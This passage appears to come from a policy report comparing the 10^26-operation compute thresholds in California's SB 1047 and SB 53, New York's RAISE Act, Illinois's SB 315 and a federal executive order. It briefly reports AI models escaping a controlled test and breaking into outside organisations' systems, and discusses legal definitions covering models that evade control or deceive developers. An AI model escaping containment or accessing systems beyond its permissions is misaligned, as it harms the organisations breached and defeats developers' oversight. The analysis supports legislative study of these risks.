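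Some of the opposition came from Wiener's own party in Washington. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener with objections in August. She and seven other House Democrats from California then wrote to Newsom, urging him to veto the bill if it passed.

Anthropic, which would have had to comply with the law, took a position between the two camps. In July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes. It objected mainly to penalizing companies for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. It wanted companies to write their own protocols and to face liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic did not dispute the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars, but it wanted the state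 to be able to raise the threshold but not lower it.

The legislature accepted much of this in August. It removed from the bill the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new office that would have issued guidance and overseen developers, and a requirement for uniform public prices. Developers would no longer have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The quality of a developer's protocol became a factor in judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care. For fine-tuned models, the legislature adopted Anthropic's figure of 10 million dollars but not its alternative of 10 per cent of the original cost.

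Other requests failed. Cloud companies still had to check their customers, the incident-reporting deadline stayed at 72 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protections still covered contractors. The amendments moved the power to reset the compute thresholds to the existing Government Operations Agency, whose regulations would have needed approval from a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. Fortune's (2024) report that the amendments removed the planned state regulator is therefore only partly right.

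Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). On 21 August Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and the company's own proposal. Anthropic now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but said it was not certain.

### Newsom's false-security argument

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

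The governor's premise that small, specialised models can be dangerous is sound, though its implications are less clear. MegaSyn, the drug discovery program that generated thousands of toxic molecules, fits his description. The Assembly committee had also conceded that models well below the threshold might one day cause critical harm.

The risk from small models does not show that 10^26 was the wrong threshold. Newsom proposed no alternative, and a threshold low enough to cover a tool like MegaSyn would also cover a great many harmless models. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses 10^26, so any objection that small models make a size threshold misleading applies to that law too.

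Newsom's warning that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security was not an argument against legislation as such. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might have to act alone. Most safety laws leave out some dangers, which misleads people only if they believe the law covers everything. Newsom gave no evidence that Californians believed this about SB 1047. If some did, it would have been easier for the state to correct them than to make up for having no law.

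Taken at face value, Newsom's argument supports wider coverage. The legislature could have kept the costly duties for the largest models and extended the ban on release to models of any size that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's whistleblower provisions already did something similar, since they let an employee of a covered developer report a dangerous model that was below the threshold. But Newsom also thought the bill demanded too much of large models and might hold back innovation, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to regulate small ones too.

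His two complaints are consistent only if the state regulates by "actual risks", as he put it, instead of size. The bill already did this in part, because its ban on release depended on risk. But developers had to protect a model from theft and be able to shut it down from the start of training, and regulators cannot measure a model's risk before it exists. His point about basic functions is also weaker than it sounds, because the same general-purpose model that corrects spelling may be able to help someone plan a cyberattack, and the bill's safety duties concerned only critical harm.

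Newsom's argument is strongest against the bill's $100 million cost condition. The legislature could have responded to evidence about dangerous small models by letting the agency lower the compute threshold, but the cost condition would still have kept those models out of the law. Newsom mentioned cost as well as size. He called for a framework that could keep pace with the technology, but did not mention the power to update the compute threshold.

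In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. They noted that 32 of the top 50 AI companies were in California. Newsom had cited the same figure as a sign of the state's lead in the industry. Wiener replied that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. His reply does not refute the claim about small models, but it does answer the conclusion Newsom drew from it, because the veto left large models unregulated as well.

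### Two houses and one governor

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed it on 28 August with 48 of its 80 members in favour, and the Senate approved the final text the next day. These legislators voted on a bill about frontier models in which the threshold was a central issue, whereas members of the European Parliament had voted on their 10^25 threshold as a detail of a very large law. However, the version that the Senate passed almost unanimously in May did not yet include the plain ban on release, the compulsory audits or the agency's power over the threshold.

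Governor Newsom then vetoed the bill, overruling both houses on his own. The whole state had elected him, and he published his reasons, whereas no European institution published its reasons for choosing 10^25. But his veto power also gave opponents who were losing in the legislature a second chance, in which they had to persuade only him. The House Democrats and Anthropic both addressed their August letters to him before the Assembly had voted.

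Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had passed the Assembly with 48 votes, six short of that threshold. Newsom vetoed it a month after the legislature had finished its work for the session, and the legislature never held an override vote. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists "Consideration of Governor's veto pending" as the bill's last action. Newsom was in his second and final term, so Californians could not vote him out as governor over the decision either.

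## California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but requires much less of the companies above it. They must publish information about their models and report serious incidents to the state, and the largest must also write and follow their own safety rules. The law does not require outside audits or forbid companies to release a dangerous model. It also drops SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, which critics had called technically infeasible, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

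Between the two bills, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. Senator Wiener drew on the report for SB 53, but the legislature followed only part of its advice on thresholds.

### What the experts said about thresholds

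The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in June. The report sorts possible thresholds by what they measure: the company (such as its number of employees), the resources used to make the model (such as training compute), the model itself (such as its score on a test of finding software flaws) or the model's impact (such as its number of users). The experts advised legislators to choose thresholds based on the law's purpose. For example, a law meant to avoid burdening start-ups could use headcount or revenue, while one meant to prevent misuse could use tests of dangerous abilities.

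The experts also said that, in practice, developers need to know early whether a law covers them, they need an agreed way to measure the quantity, and outsiders should be able to check the result. On the last point, they cited an earlier New York AI policy that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and widespread "null compliance" followed.

Compute does well on the first two considerations and fairly well on the third, but the experts concluded that it "should not be used alone". They cited the familiar objections that a compute threshold quickly becomes outdated and is a weak guide to risk. They added that text, image and video models need very different amounts of compute, and that training models on the output of other models makes compute harder to count. They thought that if legislators used compute at all, it might work best as an initial filter, as Heim and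 Koessler had also recommended.

The group was also wary of thresholds based on company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small developer could build an influential and potentially risky model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might also look small by headcount, and a size threshold could cover large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

The experts found tests of risk and measures of actual use more promising, but neither was ready. Nobody had settled which tests to trust, and the developer of an openly published model may not know how many people use it. They cited the EU's AI Act as a flexible approach because it lets the Commission consider factors other than compute.

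The experts recommended no particular number in their chapter on scope. Whatever measures the state chose, they wanted a way to update the numbers and to replace the measures altogether. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the March draft, the Institute for Law & AI agreed that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete.

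### Compute first, then revenue

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 3 × 10^25 in later reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. A company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model does not seem to become a frontier developer, because the definition counts only the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use.

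Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| When releasing a model | Publish basic facts, such as languages, intended uses and restrictions | Also summarise assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played |
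| Safety rules | None | Publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it and review it every year |
| Models used inside the company | No regular report | Send the state a confidential summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The same |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against staff who handle safety risks | Also provide an anonymous internal channel |
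| Civil penalty | None | Up to 1 million dollars per violation |

The revenue condition determines which frontier developers must write a safety framework and which can be fined. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. Each large developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its framework.

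The legislature followed the advice not to use compute alone, but it paired compute with company size, a kind of measure that had worried the experts. The compute threshold keeps a bank with billions in revenue outside the law unless it trains a frontier model. But a young company with little revenue would have only the light duties if it trained one, and a developer that built a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations would have none. The legislature did not add a test of capability or a count of users, and it did not give any official the European Commission's power to designate models below the threshold.

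The legislature acknowledged this gap in the findings at the start of the law, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Newsom had objected that SB 1047 might give the public a false sense of security about small models. SB 53 does not cover them either, though its findings make the omission explicit.

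SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's cost condition, so more developers will fall under the law as chips get cheaper.

### Bargaining and votes

In July 2025 the bill still treated all companies above 10^26 operations alike. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), proposed a revenue condition of 100 million dollars to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, and annual outside audits from 2030. Amendments on 5 September raised the revenue condition to 500 million dollars, removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars to 1 million, and took away the attorney general's power to change who was covered. The committee's next analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists these changes and gives their purpose as "to address opposition concerns".

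Anthropic and a large coalition of labour and AI safety groups supported the bill. The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored it. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final vote, also lists the California Democratic Party, the state's labour federation and the University of California among the supporters.

Trade groups again led the opposition. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless amended. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, OpenAI and Google did not oppose the bill but stressed that they wanted federal law to override differing state rules.

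The Senate had passed an early version by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, before the experts published their final report. The Assembly passed the final text on 12 September. The Senate analysis printed that night gives a preliminary count of 45 to 7, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) shows a roll call with 59 in favour, apparently the final tally. The next day the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. Only three senators had not voted in May, so at least five of the eight who voted no in September had supported the earlier version. If 59 is the final Assembly count, both majorities were large enough to override a veto, unlike those for SB 1047.

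### Advice to the legislature instead of power over the number

Under SB 1047, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027. The July version of SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar but narrower power to redefine which developers the law covered. The attorney general would have needed the legislature's permission to include less well-funded developers, or those well behind the frontier, even after finding that they posed a substantial catastrophic risk.

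The final law gives no official the power to change the thresholds. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer need changing, and in what way. Changing either threshold requires a new bill, which must pass both houses and can be vetoed by the governor. Otherwise, the thresholds remain 10^26 operations and 500 million dollars in revenue, with no adjustment for inflation.

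The department must consider whether a developer could know before training that the law would cover it, how simple that judgement would be, and whether outsiders could check it. These are close to the practical considerations in the experts' report. The Assembly committee also expected that the department could propose criteria based on capabilities, so the law kept a weaker version of the advice to allow for new measures as well as new threshold values.

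But the department must, under the law, keep the definitions aimed at models "at the frontier" and at "well-resourced" developers. As leading companies use more compute, that requirement favors a higher threshold. The Assembly committee noted that developers might eventually need less compute to build a model capable of catastrophic harm, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The department can report both developments, but only the legislature can decide whether the law should cover the most advanced models or the most dangerous ones.

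### The first year

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. When Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* described the new duties, the office had not yet released its official reporting system, but its website gave contact details in the meantime.

Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The estimate is rough, and the same article places the 10^26 threshold "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs, although Meta had reported more than a third of that amount for Llama 3.1 in 2024. An exact count is difficult because SB 53 does not require developers to publish their training compute or to notify the state when they pass the threshold. Companies largely decide for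 themselves whether the law covers them, a weakness the experts had also noticed in New York.

In November 2026, a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law. They treat which companies to cover as an open question, and count it among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also want the state to improve its capacity to evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The guide has close links to the people it concerns. Cuéllar, who had co-led the experts' report, worked on the guide before moving to Anthropic. Another of its writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers works for OpenAI.

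Events during the summer exposed a gap in the duties SB 53 places on developers. An OpenAI model escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies are on Brookings' list, so a lower compute threshold would probably have made no difference. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, then asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to make developers monitor models for such incidents during training and testing.

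SB 53 also left a gap in outside checks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to learn whether companies kept their promises. The group quoted Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

In 2026 Newsom signed two laws that begin to address the lack of independent assessors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety and risks of AI models. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the committee that had tried to put audits into SB 53. The laws prepare for independent checks, but in November Newsom's advisers were still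 recommending that the state make such checks compulsory.

Newsom had convened those advisers, a second group of experts, by executive order in September 2026. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they proposed that the state set baseline safety standards and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom presented these proposals as California's next steps two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

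### Experts first, then a vote

California's threshold has a much better public record behind it than the EU's 10^25. Anyone can read why the experts thought compute was useful and where they thought it failed. Legislators also voted on a frontier AI bill, as they had with SB 1047.

The record contains less explanation of the numbers themselves. The experts did not propose 10^26, and the committee analyses give no reason to prefer it to any other figure. Supporters defended it mainly by saying it would leave smaller companies alone. The committee explained why it wanted a revenue condition, but it cited only opponents' concerns to explain the increase from $100 million to $500 million.

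The experts' work did not involve many ordinary Californians either. The group received just over 60 submissions on its draft, the vast majority from academia, industry and civil society organisations, although the Office of the Governor of California (2025) said that the report had "incorporated robust public participation". The governor who had vetoed the first bill also commissioned the experts, so the second attempt began from his objections.

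The public had only a week between the September amendments and the Assembly's vote. The Assembly committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, and the Senate's analysis shows that some had not. It correctly describes the Department of Technology's role as advisory, but it also reprints a statement from Wiener's office and a letter from supporters, both of which incorrectly say that the attorney general could change who was covered. The opponents' letter in the same analysis objects to a $100 million threshold for compute costs that the bill no longer contained.

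The experts gave legislators better reasons and warned them about what compute cannot measure, and the vote made elected members answerable for the result. This was more democratic than having negotiators settle the threshold in private, even though the public had little part in choosing it. The legislature is also responsible for keeping the threshold up to date, and the Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

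## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The bill originally resembled the vetoed SB 1047 more than SB 53. Its threshold combined 10^26 operations with $100 million in compute costs, and it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. By March 2026, at Governor Kathy Hochul's insistence, the legislature had replaced most of it with text from SB 53. In May 2026, Illinois passed a law with the same threshold and added yearly audits.

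### The bill of June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted only the final training run toward its cost threshold, at average American cloud prices when training began. As with SB 1047, cheaper chips would have raised the compute a model needed before the law covered it. But the New York bill let no agency change the compute or cost threshold, and it did not adjust the $100 million cost threshold for inflation.

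The bill also covered distillation, in which a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The smaller model counted as a frontier model if the compute for distilling it cost more than 5 million dollars. At the prices Clark assumed in 2024, that buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the main threshold and less than the European one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that summer that thresholds can miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training. The distillation clause was an attempt to catch some of them.

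The RAISE Act's clause on distilled models would have covered few companies. The duties fell only on "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than 100 million dollars in total on computing power to train such models. A company that spent only 6 million dollars distilling another firm's model would have had a frontier model but no duties. The clause mainly stopped the biggest developers from releasing small versions of their own models outside the law. Legislators had also narrowed the clause by adding a minimum cost for distilled models, which was absent from the first version printed by the New York State Senate.

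The bill would have required a large developer to write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It would also have forbidden the developer to deploy any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model that committed a crime without meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" included the company's own use of a model for anything except training, testing and legal compliance, so the ban would have covered models the company never released. As in SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general could have sued.

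### Hochul's terms

The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor’s desk*. Hochul signed it six months later. In the meantime, Congress debated whether to block state AI laws altogether.

Opponents had already called the bill's burdens unworkable in a letter to the legislature's leaders, published by the R Street Institute as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. In September, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an article for Andreessen Horowitz, that proposals in New York and California risked overstepping the states' constitutional powers because most of the costs would fall elsewhere. The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, later said that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying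 to kill or weaken it, but they gave no breakdown.

Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and Bores settled on a compromise that took much of California's text but kept several of New York's provisions. They carried it out by chapter amendment, the New York practice in which the governor signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will change it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the memo in which Hochul made her signature conditional on the changes.

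Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January, and the Senate passed it by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January, according to the bill tracker PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*. The Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. Read literally, the law therefore banned the release of dangerous frontier models for about a week, though nobody is known to have enforced the ban.

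The 58 to 1 vote is weaker evidence of what senators wanted than the June vote. Hochul had signed the bill relying on a promise, and if legislators broke it, they could expect her to veto later bills instead of bargaining over them. The governor and a sponsor had negotiated the amendment's substance in private, but its text was public and the vote was recorded. Senators had about three weeks to read it before they voted, and Assembly members had two months.

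In both California and New York, the legislature voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and an elected governor prevented the ban from lasting. Newsom's objections to SB 1047 shaped SB 53, and Hochul modeled New York's law on SB 53, so New Yorkers could not vote for the governor who influenced much of their law.

### What became of each provision

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced the RAISE Act's main article.

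| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | The same, explicitly including fine-tuning |
| Compute cost of the model | More than 100 million dollars | No condition |
| Distilled models | Covered above 5 million dollars | Covered only if they pass 10^26 themselves |
| Developers with the main duties | More than 100 million dollars spent on frontier training | More than 500 million dollars in annual revenue |
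| Scale of harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or 1 billion dollars | More than 50 people, or more than 1 billion dollars |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | The same, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 million dollars, then 30 million | 1 million dollars, then 3 million |
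| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes the scope of the two laws as "identical" apart from a few qualifiers. New York exempts universities doing academic research and applies its law only to models developed, deployed or operated in the state.

The change from spending to revenue affects young companies most. A start-up that spent 150 million dollars training a model but earned little would have faced the full duties under the June bill. It now has only the light duties it would have under SB 53, and the attorney general cannot seek the law's main penalties if the start-up neglects them. But without the cost condition, the law will continue to cover models above 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper.

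Some of California's text is stricter than the text it replaced. The definition of catastrophic risk now includes a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must also assess the risks of models they use only internally and send summaries to the state.

But the definition of a reportable incident became much narrower. Under the June bill, a model acting on its own initiative, or a critical failure of the controls on it, counted if it gave clear evidence of increased risk. Under the amended law, loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, if it leads to a catastrophe, or if the model has deceived its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Had it been in force, the June bill would probably have required a report when OpenAI's model escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, but the amended law might not require one.

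New York also kept some rules that California lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will enforce the law and can add reporting requirements by regulation. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its ownership and contacts and paid its share of the costs. This is the only remaining power to forbid a model, and it depends on filing and payment rather than on the model's danger. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, which helps with a weakness of SB 53. The office has no stated power to change the 10^26 threshold, though from 2028 its annual report can recommend amendments to the legislature.

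In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes called the result "an enormous win for the safety of our communities", and Bores said that "we should be in charge of the future, not a handful of AI giants". Their statement emphasized where the law goes beyond California's, including fines of up to 3 million dollars for repeat violations, which is three times California's maximum but a tenth of what their own bill had proposed. They did not mention the ban on release. Bores still had reason to accept the compromise if the alternatives were California's text unchanged or no law.

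### Illinois adds audits

Illinois legislators had several models to choose from. A House bill from early 2026, summarised in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have created a "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act", which is the official name of SB 53. A Senate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would instead have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could have met that condition by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements.

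The bill that passed was SB 315, sponsored by Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech. The House approved it 110 to 0, as Capitol News Illinois reported, and the Senate 52 to 5. All five opponents were Republicans, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

SB 315 takes its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue from California, and its 72-hour deadline and penalties from New York. It adds a yearly audit of each large developer by an independent third party. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other (Mondaq, 2026). The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report and give the full report to the state on request. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but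 the duties to have a safety framework and an audit begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Two attempts to require audits in California had failed. In Illinois, the audit requirement stayed in the bill with the support of two of the companies that would have to pay for the audits. Anthropic says it was the first AI developer to back the bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 315 one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country. OpenAI released its own governance framework, written to fit the rules of all three states, on the day the House voted.

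OpenAI had told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was better placed to lead, but that the company was open to a coordinated approach by the states. This helps explain its support for SB 315. By then two large states had enacted the threshold and most of the duties, so a third similar law added little besides the audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes these as compliance audits, and SB 315, unlike SB 1047, has no ban on release for a developer to comply with.

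### Where New York and Illinois got the number

The first printed version of the RAISE Act, from March 2025, already contained thresholds of 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars. SB 1047 is the obvious source, since it used the same two conditions and measured cost the same way. New York's legislators amended the bill twice before passing it, setting a minimum cost for distilled models but leaving the 10^26 threshold unchanged.

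The findings in the 2026 amendment explain why transparency and incident reports are useful, but do not discuss compute. They list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI for New Yorkers, which looks like wording left over from California legislation. Another Illinois bill contains a finding about developers "taking due care" that is almost identical to one of New York's.

Illinois legislators modelled SB 315 on the two earlier laws to further a national standard, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. The sponsors' public arguments were about whether to regulate at all. Edly-Allen said that legislators could not repeat their hands-off approach to social media, and Didech compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel. Capitol News Illinois reported that the law applied above 500 million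 dollars in revenue and "a massive computing measurement", so a voter could have read its account without learning what the measurement was.

Both states seem to have adopted 10^26 for consistency. Neither legislature is known to have published a reason for choosing it over another number, and California's had not explained it either. Legislators in New York and Illinois deliberated instead about distilled models, deadlines, a new office, and audits. They may have discussed the threshold in unrecorded meetings, but a serious proposal for a different one would probably have appeared in an amendment.

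Legislatures often copy each other's laws, and this is often sensible. A member of the Illinois House has no laboratory and little staff, and can reasonably rely on a state that has spent two years on a subject. Members still answer to their voters for what they copy. But in this case, nobody had done the work of justifying the number. California's experts had recommended none, and the 10^26 in SB 1047 was the figure from President Biden's executive order, since rescinded. Three elected legislatures have now accepted that figure, which gives it legal authority in three states but is not evidence that it is the right one.

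### One standard for three states

A shared threshold simplifies compliance. Frontier developers release their models nationwide, so Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a de facto national standard, and Mondaq advises companies to run a single compliance programme for all of them. If New York had kept its June text, a developer would have had to check its compute spending for one state and its revenue for another, and count distilled models only in New York. Any company with 500 million dollars in revenue could afford that, but a common threshold also considerably weakens the main argument for overriding state AI laws, which is that they create a "patchwork" of conflicting rules.

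Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* makes a similar case about state AI laws in general. It cites an Institute for Family Studies survey, which found that only 33 of the 276 AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 regulate how private businesses develop or use AI. This mainly shows that there are few binding rules. The three frontier laws are better evidence that the rules agree.

The states also gain some authority by acting together. A company can threaten to withhold its models from one state more credibly than from three of the largest. New York's office may pass incident reports to other government bodies, which is more useful when those bodies cover the same companies. A common approach is easier for Congress to adopt, and Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports that a House draft would roughly adopt the states' approach.

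John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market American Enterprise Institute. He thinks mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument for the duties the states chose, but a weaker one for the threshold, which is itself a detailed rule that can become outdated as the technology changes.

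Will Rinehart, a fellow at the same institute, is less comfortable with states setting national policy. He told Reason that any comprehensive AI regulation in California would probably become the national standard. In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute compared state laws with effects elsewhere to fumes escaping from a laboratory hood. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* argues that the worst state proposals spread fastest. These critics are right that people in the other 47 states did not elect anyone who voted on the 10^26 threshold. But the laws apply to a handful of very large companies and mostly require them to publish and report information. Congress, which is elected by voters in every state, can replace the laws whenever it agrees on something else.

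A more serious objection is that uniformity makes the number hard to change. If California's Department of Technology recommended a different threshold and the legislature agreed, California could change its own law, but that would break the common standard, and developers could object to the resulting patchwork. To keep the standard, three legislatures would have to pass the same change and three governors would have to sign it. California's first recommendations are also due a year before New York's. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for the others, whether or not 10^26 is a good threshold.

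Other states may not follow the three that agree. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also rely on published safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but state proposals still differ on definitions and scope. A legislature therefore has some room to try another threshold or another measure.

New York gave up one such trial when it dropped the distillation clause. The clause was narrow, but had it taken effect, other states could have seen whether developers could apply it and whether it covered important models. They can still learn from New York's public list of developers after 2027 and from Illinois's audits after 2028. But because all three states use the same threshold, there will be no results from a different one to compare with 10^26.

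## The US federal level: executive orders and bills in Congress

The 10^26 threshold that California, New York and Illinois share comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. No legislature had voted on the figure before then. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Congress has never enacted a compute threshold. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would use the same threshold and, as introduced, would stop the states from enforcing their laws that use it.

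### A placeholder from the White House

Biden's order required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training, or planned to train, a very large model, how they protected it from theft, and how it had performed in safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Congress had therefore authorised this kind of reporting in general terms, decades before these models existed.

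The order left it to the department to define which models and computers the duty covered, and to update the definition regularly. Until the department did so, three figures applied:

- 10^26 operations for any model
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of computers in one data centre

At its full rated speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

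The order gave no reason for any of these figures and cited no sources, though the July 2023 paper that had suggested 10^26 is a plausible source for that number. In September 2024 the department proposed rules that kept 10^26 and required quarterly reports. It had not finished the rules when Trump revoked the order.

Biden's executive order already used a threshold of 10^26 operations when Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. That was a good reason for state legislators to choose the same number, because companies would have to count their operations only once, against one threshold. The reason disappeared when the order was revoked, but New York's bill of March 2025 and California's SB 53 both kept the number. By then the main argument for it was that earlier bills had used it. Biden's order had treated 10^26 as a stopgap until officials worked out something better, but California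 and New York wrote it into statutes that only their legislatures can change.

None of the three states copied the federal threshold for biological models, which was a thousand times lower than the general one. At the prices Clark assumed in 2024, 10^23 operations cost about 69,000 dollars, so this threshold could have covered small, specialised models of the kind Governor Newsom said SB 1047 ignored. It would not have covered MegaSyn, which worked with chemical compounds, but it gave legislatures a precedent for answering Newsom with a second threshold.

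S. 5616, a Senate bill from the previous Congress, also borrowed the order's capacity of 10^20 operations to define a covered data centre.

### Reviews without a number

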